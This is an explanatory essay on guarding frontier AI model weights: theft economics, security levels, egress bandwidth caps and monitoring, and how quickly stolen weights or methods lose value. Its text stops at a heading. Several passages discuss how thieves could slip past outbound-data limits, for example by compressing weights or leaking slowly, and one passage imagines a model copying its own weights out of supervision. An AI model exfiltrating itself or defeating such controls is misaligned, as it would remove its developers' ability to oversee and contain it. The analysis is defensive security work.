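# Model weight security if AI capability comes to depend on algorithms and accumulated experience

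## What model weights are and why they are guarded

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. They determine how the model responds to an input, such as a question, and are stored in a file that anyone with suitable hardware can run. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the file costs almost nothing. Governments and AI companies therefore treat theft of the weights as the main way a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, could spread from the company that built it to a criminal group or a rival state.

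This view assumes that most of what makes a model capable is in the file. But training methods matter too, and so may the knowledge an AI system gathers while it works. If capability came to depend mainly on either of these, or if training became cheap enough for many groups to repeat, guarding the file perfectly would protect much less than it does now.

### How training produces weights

Today's leading models are neural networks: layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, which is its weight. In the textbook case a unit takes numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by the weight on its connection, adds a constant b, and passes on a simple function of the total:

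y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Security specialists usually count the constants as weights too, since training sets them in the same way. A training program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the task is to predict what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions.

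Training draws on compute, data and methods. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model, and data are the examples it learns from. Methods are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, including the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections), ways of cleaning data and procedures for each stage of training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls these methods algorithmic insights. Methods and compute partly substitute for each other. A method that halves the processing needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it.

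Developers train a model in two main stages, both of which change its weights. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge but few useful behaviours. Post-training adds skills and shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

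Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, and it ordinarily doesn't change the weights. Reasoning models write out long intermediate working during inference before they answer, and they do better when they have more compute for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress used to come largely from bigger models and bigger pretraining runs, but since January 2025 it has come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during inference.

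### Closed and open-weight models

With a closed model, the developer keeps the file and sells access to the model. Customers send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The developer can log these requests, refuse some of them and cut off a customer. Some developers also let customers customize a closed model without giving them the file.

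Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, are models whose weights anyone may download. The term is narrower than "open source" because most developers of these models don't release their training code and data. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines, study it and adapt it, which is important to researchers and to companies that can't afford pretraining. Users can also remove the model's safeguards with a little further training, and the developer can't recall copies that have been downloaded.

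Guarding weights that are already public is pointless, so only frontier models, those at or near the highest capability at the time, are worth guarding, and only while they stay ahead of what anyone can download. That lead is short. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model on cyber tasks trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier measurements.

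Keeping the weights private doesn't keep all of a model's capability private. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, without needing access to its weights. Three US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this to leading American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

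### Why weights became the thing to guard

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, makes the most influential argument for treating weights as the control point in AI, meaning the thing that someone can guard or withhold so that others cannot gain a capability. It gives two reasons. First, the weights are the product of all the compute, data and methods that went into them, so a thief who takes the file avoids the whole expense. Second, weights are easier to protect than the alternatives. Many staff need to know a model's architecture, and it is a small enough piece of information for an engineer to remember after leaving. Training data often come from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of them.

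This reasoning yields four tests, which apply equally well to a training method or an agent's notes:

- Concentration: is the thing in few places, within reach of few people?
- Recreation: is it slow or costly for an outsider to make again?
- Detection: is it hard to carry off unseen?
- Sufficiency: does having it confer the capability, or does the holder need other scarce things as well?

Guarding model weights is useful only if they are hard to recreate, because a rival who can easily build a substitute has no need to steal them. The harm a theft would do depends on whether the weights are sufficient by themselves to provide the capability. Something insufficient by itself can still be worth withholding. Advanced chips, for example, do nothing on their own, but nobody trains a frontier model without them.

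Weights stay concentrated only if the developer works to keep them that way. RAND lists five settings in which they need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations on a customer's premises. Most people who work with a model need only its outputs, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that returns nothing else. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, RAND's lead author, explains why the number of people with full read access matters so much. If a company has 50 such employees, is 98 per cent sure that each will not leak the file, and their choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent.

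Weights are best protected against being recreated, since an outsider would need the compute, the data and the methods to reproduce them. Detecting their theft is less certain. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so a defender can watch for transfers of that size or cap the rate at which data leave the machines that hold them. But the experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought them an excellent defence with almost no drawbacks, while others thought them useless and extremely damaging to legitimate use.

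RAND named only two other things a thief needs to use stolen weights: the architecture, which may be inferable from the file itself, and compute for inference, which it priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Nevo added some machine-learning skill to the list and called all of these "fairly small potatoes" compared with the cost of producing the weights. Once the thief runs the model independently, the developer can no longer monitor it, and further training can remove its built-in refusals. But reasoning models, which came later, use far more tokens per question than the models of early 2024 did, so a thief who wants to run one at scale now needs a large supply of chips.

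### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of security

To work out how much protection is enough, RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins, and rated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. It then assembled a minimum set of protections against each class, producing security levels SL1 to SL5. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

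| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access |
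| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support |

SL2 mostly requires good ordinary practice, such as encrypting data, using strong log-ins, and keeping weights on servers rather than laptops. SL3 adds restricted interfaces and a programme against insider threats. At SL4, the company must use hardware to limit outgoing data. At SL5, it must protect the weights with eight independent layers of security and keep them on a completely isolated network except when serving users. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

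These levels are untested expert estimates. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that SL3 would hold against every attacker, while others believed that no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND counted one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. But skilled intruders often go undiscovered for years, so the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe.

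### Three changes that would weaken the case

The difference between a frontier model and an ordinary one could come to depend on a compact idea that an engineer could explain in a conversation. This has partly happened already. The transformer, the architecture behind most current models, is a small idea of great value, and experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that an insight of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call. But the transformer alone never gave anyone a capable model, because its users still needed chips, data and engineers. An idea that would let a small group reach the frontier without those things remains hypothetical. If one were found, weights would no longer be hard to recreate for anyone who knew it, and the idea itself would be very hard to guard.

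Retraining has also become cheaper, but only for capabilities that are no longer new. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a result takes an eighth as much compute two years later. But developers have also increased the training compute for frontier models about fivefold a year, so matching the newest model has not become cheaper, and doing so on a small group's budget is still hypothetical.

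The remaining possibility is that capability builds up in an agent's memory. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. Its memory consists of the notes, facts or past episodes that it saves and reads back in later tasks. Agents with such memory are already in use, but it is still hypothetical that memory could hold so much of the capability that a thief with the weights alone would get a much weaker system. In that case the weights would not be sufficient on their own, and the memory store would need guarding too.

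If models keep learning after release, which is called continual learning, the value of guarding their weights would depend largely on where that learning is stored. It can go into an outside store or into the weights themselves. Developers already do some of both, with databases of recent facts and repeated rounds of further training. An outside store may sit on a customer's machines, where the developer can't protect it. Learning that goes into the weights makes the weights file more valuable to a thief, which strengthens the case for guarding it.

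## The gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of copying it

The argument for guarding weights comes down to a subtraction. A thief avoids paying for research, data and training, and pays instead for the theft and for the chips to run the model:

saving = (research + data + training) − (theft + running costs)

As long as training a model costs much more than copying it, theft is the cheapest way to get a frontier capability, and a defender who prevents theft forces rivals to pay the full price. Both costs have grown since RAND made this argument in 2024.

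### What a thief avoids paying

RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, its 2025 model. The run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, equivalent to running about 28,000 chips for a year. In a study of 45 earlier frontier models, Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year.

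Before the final training run, developers pay for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. The share was about 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

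Spending has risen steeply since then. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate what a thief would save.

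Stealing a model like OpenAI's of 2024 could save a thief $500 million or $5 billion, depending on what the thief already knows. Without the stolen model, a newcomer would have to repeat the experiments as well as the final training run. An experienced rival could skip many of the experiments, because it can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours and the behaviour of released models. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this in three companies' accounts. They reasoned that a follower should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

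Still, the reasoning matters for anyone deciding what to guard. If a developer keeps its methods secret, its weights carry the value of all the experiments behind them. If the methods get out, stealing the weights saves a competent rival little more than the final run, which on OpenAI's 2024 figures was a tenth of the bill. (A fall in the cost of training itself would shrink the saving further.)

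Stealing a model is usually cheap compared with training it. RAND allows up to $10 million for a standard operation by a leading state agency. If an operation at that price captured a model like Grok 4, it would save the thief 49 times its cost on the final training run alone. For a top-priority operation, RAND allows up to $1 billion. At that price, the thief would lose money on the final run, so the theft would be worthwhile only if the thief put a high value on the research behind the model or on getting the model early.

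Subtracting the cost of copying a model from the cost of training it gives a better estimate of what theft is worth to a rival company or state than to a criminal group, which could not have trained a frontier model however much it spent. Theft is the only way such a group could get one, so the developer's costs are a poor guide to how much it would pay.

### Why a large file is easier to defend

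Take an illustrative model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers), each stored in one byte. The file is 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, it leaves the building in about 13 minutes:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

If the defender lets only 1 gigabyte a day out of the machines that hold the weights, copying the same file takes 1,000 days. Real frontier models are probably larger than this one. Elon Musk has put Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters, which would triple both transfer times.

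Such a cap is called an outbound or egress limit, and its main advantage is that the defender doesn't have to predict the method of attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have taken more than 10 gigabytes, even with complete control of the machines inside. The same cap would do little to protect emails or source code, which are small enough to leave unnoticed in ordinary traffic.

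However, the limit has to leave room for the model's answers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a companion post to that paper, estimates that about 20 AI safety researchers using models and agents received some 5 gigabytes a week, so a limit of 1 gigabyte a day would serve a team of about 30. That might suit a model that a company keeps for a few of its own staff, but it wouldn't work for a public service. By the post's guess, OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a frontier model, so a limit set just above normal traffic would delay a thief by about a day.

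In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt explained why a limit on outgoing data might work anyway. If developers expected a top model to generate far more text than it saw in training, they would do better to spend more on training a better model. Greenblatt therefore expected the data sent out over a model's lifetime to exceed the size of its weights by no more than a few orders of magnitude. Much of what a model processes also doesn't have to leave the data centre, because users already have their own prompts and a reasoning model's long intermediate working can stay inside.

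Greenblatt's other idea was to compress the answers. A weaker model, which the developer can afford to lose, sits on both sides of the boundary and predicts what the strong model will write next. Only the corrections have to cross. Rinberg and colleagues tested several versions of this, and the companion post converts the results into the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model from a service that normally sends out 1 terabyte a day:

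| How answers cross the boundary | Minimum time to steal the weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 1 day |
| Text compressed with a language model's predictions | 5 days |
| The same, with the predicting model tuned to each topic | 10 days |
| The strong model first rewrites its answer more briefly | 20 days |
| The strong model answers only yes-or-no questions from a weaker one | 250 days |

The times are rough and depend on the kind of text. The scheme in the last row is not yet practical. A small model attempts a problem, asks the large one ten yes-or-no questions, and then revises its answer. This fixed 23 to 72 per cent of the problems the small model first got wrong on easier tests, but only 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones.

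Weights are generally harder to compress than text, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that an attacker who accepts some loss of quality can compress them enough to cut these transfer times considerably.

However, a thief can rarely use the whole allowance. Filling the outgoing link with weights would leave no room for customers' answers, and the service would visibly fail. A thief who used only 1 per cent of the allowance to stay hidden would need 100 times as long. The limit gives defenders more time to detect the theft, and monitoring pushes the thief to go slowly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining the limit with monitoring and requiring every message leaving the server to match an incoming request.

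Greenblatt, who disclaimed any expertise in security, gave a cap on outbound data about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could extract weights without physically breaking in, and about a 60 per cent chance of being a useful line of defence. At least one developer has since adopted the idea. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures for its Claude Opus 4 model. It expected the limits to become tight enough, over time, to make theft before detection very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet that tight. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would enforce the cap in hardware, on the stated assumption that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the system.

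Even if the limit holds, two risks remain. An intruder who controls the servers could run the model there, unmonitored, until someone notices. Greenblatt considered this much less bad than losing the file, but still a serious problem. The second risk is that the limit protects only large files. Companies often customize a model with an adapter, a small file of changes to the weights, and a 100-megabyte adapter would get out in under two and a half hours at 1 gigabyte a day. A written description of a training method would get out in less than a second. If capability moved into files that small, the limit would no longer protect it.

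### What a thief could do with the file

A stolen model is worth only what the thief can do with it. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that describes itself as hastily written, lists seven possible motives for theft and argues against several of them.

Misuse is the most convincing motive for stealing a model. The thief can train away the model's refusals and use it for purposes such as mass surveillance or weapons development, with no developer watching. The thief doesn't need to attract customers or keep up with competitors. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo called this the greater worry because, if a model can help someone do something terrible, it makes no difference that the developer has a better one a few months later. Open-weight models weaken the motive somewhat, since the thief gains only the capabilities that the best free models don't yet have.

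Selling public access to a stolen model is a poor plan. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices, and that a developer could respond to the theft of an unreleased model by releasing its best one. Anthropic's accounts support this. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion against $5.6 billion in compute costs, so the company could have halved its prices and still covered its compute. A public service would also expose the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to give a known response to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious model.

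A private sale to another government avoids these problems, and Banerjee imagines a price of $100 million or more. But the buyer would need a great many chips of its own and would have to be willing to pay that much for a lead of a few months over free alternatives. That leaves few buyers besides states already competing to build advanced AI, and some of them could attempt the theft themselves.

Research is a more complicated motive, because the thief might want to learn the developer's methods or to use the model itself. Banerjee says the file reveals the architecture but not much else about how the developer trained the model. However, if the model had trained on the company's internal documents or had gone on learning in use, a thief might get secrets out of it by asking. A reader replied that developers probably don't put their methods in the training data. Banerjee also concedes that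 anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the methods too, so how little the file reveals about them is less of a protection than it seems.

Using the model is a much stronger motive, particularly if the developer hasn't released it. Banerjee's example is a future model that makes AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own laboratories and perhaps overtake the leader. Thiergart and colleagues treat a company close to automating its research as a primary case for the highest level of security. But the country would still need computing power for experiments. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, much of it experiments, and a model doing AI research would have to run experiments too. A country short of chips could run fewer of them, so it would gain less from the theft.

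An ideological thief might publish the weights. Banerjee thinks this unlikely, since a state that did so would harm its diplomatic relations and activists probably lack the skill to break in. But weights leaked from Meta and Mistral did end up online, which gives some reason for doubt. Unlike thieves with other motives, one who publishes the model doesn't have to pay to run it, because everyone who downloads it pays for their own chips.

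The remaining thief Banerjee considers is the model itself, which could copy its weights to a place where nobody supervises it. A limit on outbound data works against a model the same way it works against a person. A model that got past the limit would still need to find hardware to run on, as any other thief would.

### What it costs to run a stolen model

A successful criminal group could afford the hardware to run one copy. Nvidia's H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the illustrative 1-terabyte model would need 13 chips just to store its weights, and a thief would probably use two eight-chip servers. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, so 16 chips would cost between $210,000 and $420,000 a year, less than a thousandth of the cost of training Grok 4.

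The cost of running a model grows with use. Suppose, again for illustration, that an agent generates 10 million tokens a day, or about 115 a second. At RAND's 2024 price of half a cent per thousand tokens, the agent would cost $50 a day to run, or about $18,000 a year. Ten agents would cost about $180,000 a year, and about 27,000 would cost as much each year as Grok 4 cost to train.

Reasoning models have also raised the price of answering a single question. At half a cent per thousand tokens, a 500-token answer costs a quarter of a cent, while a problem that takes 200,000 tokens of reasoning costs a dollar. If a model does its best work only with long reasoning or with many copies running at once, someone who copies the weights gets its full capability only if they can pay for that much computation.

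A large company or a state with its own data centres would have to pay to run any model, whether it stole the weights or trained them, so theft still saves it the whole cost of training. But that saving is a smaller share of the total when the model is expensive to run. If training costs $500 million and a year's use costs $5 billion, stealing the weights removes less than a tenth of the total. Chips then become the bigger obstacle, and withholding them slows a rival more than protecting the weights does.

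How big an obstacle this is depends on the supply of AI hardware, which is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there is plenty of hardware outside their control. It also estimates, in a report listed in *The finances of AI*, that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

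Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so a given amount of compute supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A stolen model doesn't change, so it would get cheaper to run each year if those gains carry over to it. The newest models may still become more expensive to use well if developers keep finding ways to get better results from extra inference.

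Few thieves could match the computing power that developers have reserved. Tully puts Anthropic's contracts for computing capacity and equipment at $630 billion, about 70 per cent of which it cannot cancel. A thief also needs software that splits the model across many chips and handles many requests together. Free versions exist for open-weight models, but an unfamiliar architecture may take skilled work to support, and Nevo warned that a thief can't always infer the exact architecture from the weights. The thief also doesn't get the staff, data and experiments that will produce the next model, so the stolen model's value as a competitive asset falls as the developer builds newer ones.

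These obstacles hinder some thieves much more than others. A small group planning one attack may need only a few agents for a few weeks. A country that wants to speed up its economy or its research needs enormous computing capacity, but most countries with that capacity also have capable intelligence services, so running costs offer little protection against them. Russia is the clearest exception, because it has a skilled intelligence service but few advanced chips. Nevo described how a group that analysts link to Russia's foreign intelligence service planted hidden access in 18,000 organisations through updates to SolarWinds software, and went undetected for about 14 months. Such a state might well be able to steal a frontier model and use it for selected intelligence or cyber operations, but not across its whole economy.

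## How fast stolen weights and stolen methods lose their value

A stolen model stays as good as it was on the day of the theft, while its developer goes on building better ones. The thief can run it immediately, with no research of its own. A stolen training method can't be run by itself, but the thief can use it in every model it trains until a better method comes along. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast the "deployable capability" of a weights file with the "generative advantage" of a method.

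Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Learning the technique before its publication would have made every language model a rival trained afterwards more useful, though it would not have given the rival a model. Such an advantage ends when other developers discover the stolen method themselves or a better one replaces it. The researchers think this can take anything from weeks to years.

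### How fast methods are improving

Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Two published ideas may explain most of that gain. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the move from an older architecture to the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

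For 2024 and 2025, the best evidence is on the cost of running models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) matched benchmark results with archived price lists and found that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers explain part of the decline. To isolate the effect of methods, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because anyone can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left an efficiency gain of about threefold a year.

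Estimates for training are higher but much less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They then took three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, and estimated how much capability extra compute buys. Any improvement at the frontier that compute couldn't explain, they credited to methods:

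yearly gain from methods = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Capability rises by 0.297 a year at a fixed amount of training compute, and by 0.168 when compute grows 2.7-fold. The second number is less reliable. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, giving most weight to the cost of running models. The result was about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Threefold is therefore a reasonable working figure, but the true rate could easily be twice that.

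In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The data suggest that the loss has recently started falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

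This doesn't mean that methods are now improving seven times as fast, because a bigger training run also lowers the loss and the jump may be a one-off. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then put two years of research into one model. Mowshowitz (2026) also mentions possible measurement problems in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, including a small test set and a change in how the models divide text into tokens.

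Loss also doesn't capture the effects of training after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, but they scored 127 and 149 on capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. The acceleration also hasn't appeared in broader measures. The ECI and a similar index stayed on trend, according to a METR research note reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Those indices are a better guide than loss to how fast a stolen model falls behind, because a thief wants the finished model's capabilities.

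### A worked example

Suppose the leading developer's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, threefold from better methods and fivefold from more processing power. The thief is a rival developer with a tenth of the leader's processing power and methods a third as efficient, so its effective compute is a thirtieth of the leader's. Its effective compute also grows 15-fold a year. Assume too that a model's quality depends only on the effective compute used to make it.

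Set the leader's effective compute at the time of the theft to 1. The stolen weights stay at 1. After t years, the thief's own newest model is at:

15ᵗ ÷ 30 with its own methods

15ᵗ ÷ 10 with stolen methods, since only the gap in compute remains

The thief's own models catch up with the stolen weights when 15ᵗ = 30:

t = log 30 ÷ log 15 = 1.26 years, or about 15 months

If the thief takes the methods instead, its models reach the level of the weights it could have stolen when 15ᵗ = 10, after 0.85 years, or about 10 months. The weights are more useful until then, but the methods are more useful afterward because they keep improving each new model while the weights stay the same.

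The methods take longer to overtake the weights in total benefit to the thief, measured by adding up each month's lead. The weights start 4.9 doublings of effective compute ahead of the thief's own models, but this lead shrinks to zero over 15 months. The methods give a steady lead of 1.6 doublings, so their total passes that of the weights after about 23 months.

That comparison generously assumes that the thief keeps its new advantage. When methods improve threefold a year, a thief whose methods are a factor of 3 behind is a year behind. If it would have learned the same techniques a year later anyway, through leaks or its own research, the benefit of stealing them shrinks to zero over 12 months. The total benefit is then only a quarter of the benefit of stealing the weights, and the thief could not have trained a model as good as the one it could have stolen at any time in those 12 months.

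Rivals with a lot of compute have most to gain from stealing methods, while those with little have most to gain from stealing weights. A rival with as much compute as the leader, and methods a factor of 3 behind, could build a better model than the stolen one in about 5 months, whereas stealing the methods would put it level with the leader. A rival with a thousandth of the leader's compute would need about 35 months to surpass the stolen model with its own methods, and 31 with stolen methods.

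Because the rate of progress is so uncertain, the table varies the improvement in methods across the range that Ho and colleagues found. It still assumes that compute grows fivefold a year and that the thief has a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Stolen weights beat the thief's own models for | Stolen weights beat stolen methods for | As the third column, if the thief's methods are a year behind rather than a factor of 3 |
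|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 25 months | 17 months | 17 months |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 15 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 12 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 7 months | 5 months | 14 months |

Faster progress makes stolen weights obsolete sooner if the thief's methods stay a factor of 3 behind. But if those methods stay a year behind, faster progress also widens the gap the thief has to close. The two effects nearly cancel, so stolen weights last 14 to 17 months at every rate of progress in the table. A slowdown in chip purchases would have a larger effect. If compute only doubled each year while methods improved threefold, stolen weights would beat the thief's own models for about 23 months.

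So far the example assumes the stolen model stays the same, but a thief can keep training it. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) examines open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their ECI scores still rose over time, about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, probably because of better post-training and more compute at inference. If a thief could improve a stolen model at that rate, the thief's own models would take 31 months to catch up with it instead of 15. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate is 35 to 75 per cent, which gives a range of 23 to 60 months.

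I would treat those numbers as an upper limit. Ivanov compared different models rather than repeatedly retraining one old base, and the result may not apply to closed models. The thief would also need good post-training methods and the compute to apply them. Stealing both the weights and the post-training methods would therefore gain a thief more than the separate calculations suggest.

### Open-weight models as a second clock

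A stolen file gives no further advantage once an equally good open-weight model is available to download, whatever the thief could have trained.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had been rising by about 14 points a year. In May 2026 it had found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points since January, compared with about 7 points in an earlier reading. At 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, but Epoch AI put the lag at four months. An 8-point gap matches a four-month lag only if the frontier was rising by about 24 points a year at the time.

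More recent measurements cover particular skills, and most show a lag nearer to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks.

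Public benchmarks may overstate the capability of open-weight models, since developers can tune a model to tests they can see. *How far behind are open models* compares models on 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A reasonable range for the overall lag is four to ten months.

For the thief in the example, free models would overtake the stolen weights after about seven months, long before its own models did at 15. Stolen methods do even worse on this comparison. With a tenth of the leader's compute and all of its methods, the thief would be training models about 10 months behind the leader's, when it could download one that was only seven months behind. To beat the free model it would need more compute:

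15^(7/12) ≈ 5

The thief would need at least a fifth of the leader's compute, or two-fifths if open-weight models lagged by only four months and about a tenth if they lagged by ten. Very few organisations have that much compute.

Post-training methods are an exception, because a thief can apply them to an open-weight model and skip pretraining. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out these methods, and techniques for getting more from a model during inference, as cheap enough for small teams or even individuals to use.

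Stolen weights lose value as some developers release open-weight models close to the frontier, but these releases could stop. The developers can make such models partly because they train on the answers of closed models. If that became harder, or if they began keeping their best weights private, stolen weights would hold their value for longer.

### The case for guarding methods first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies had their priorities in the wrong order and that training methods needed the strictest protection "years before" weights did. He was concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, which he thought plausible by 2027.

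Aschenbrenner argued that a model stolen in 2024 would be obsolete by the time AGI arrived, but that companies were already inventing the methods that would produce AGI. He expected developers to run short of human-written text to train on, and thought they would get past this with reinforcement learning and data that models generate themselves. A country that missed those ideas would be stuck however many chips it had. The ideas were also poorly protected. Thousands of people had access to the important secrets, and leading companies had only recently stopped publishing their methods, so few of them had experience keeping secrets.

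He also estimated that, with gains of about half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year, American companies could build up an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute if they kept their methods secret. He compared this with US export controls, which he thought might raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies about threefold.

At that rate, a 10- to 100-fold advantage is two to four years of progress, so the argument holds only if rivals stay that far behind on methods, and they haven't. In the worked example, the seven-month lag for open-weight models corresponds to about a fivefold gap in effective compute, which reflects the shortage of chips as well as any difference in methods.

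Either leaks or independent discovery could explain the small gap, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell which. Aschenbrenner predicted that the secrets would leak within one to two years unless security improved. If leaks are the main cause, guarding methods could widen the gap a great deal, but better security would achieve little if rivals would work out the methods for themselves within months.

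Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe for making the model wouldn't help China much, but that weights would become critical once a model could do AI research. He thought the necessary security would take years to build, so he wanted work on it to start immediately.

### Why methods need compute

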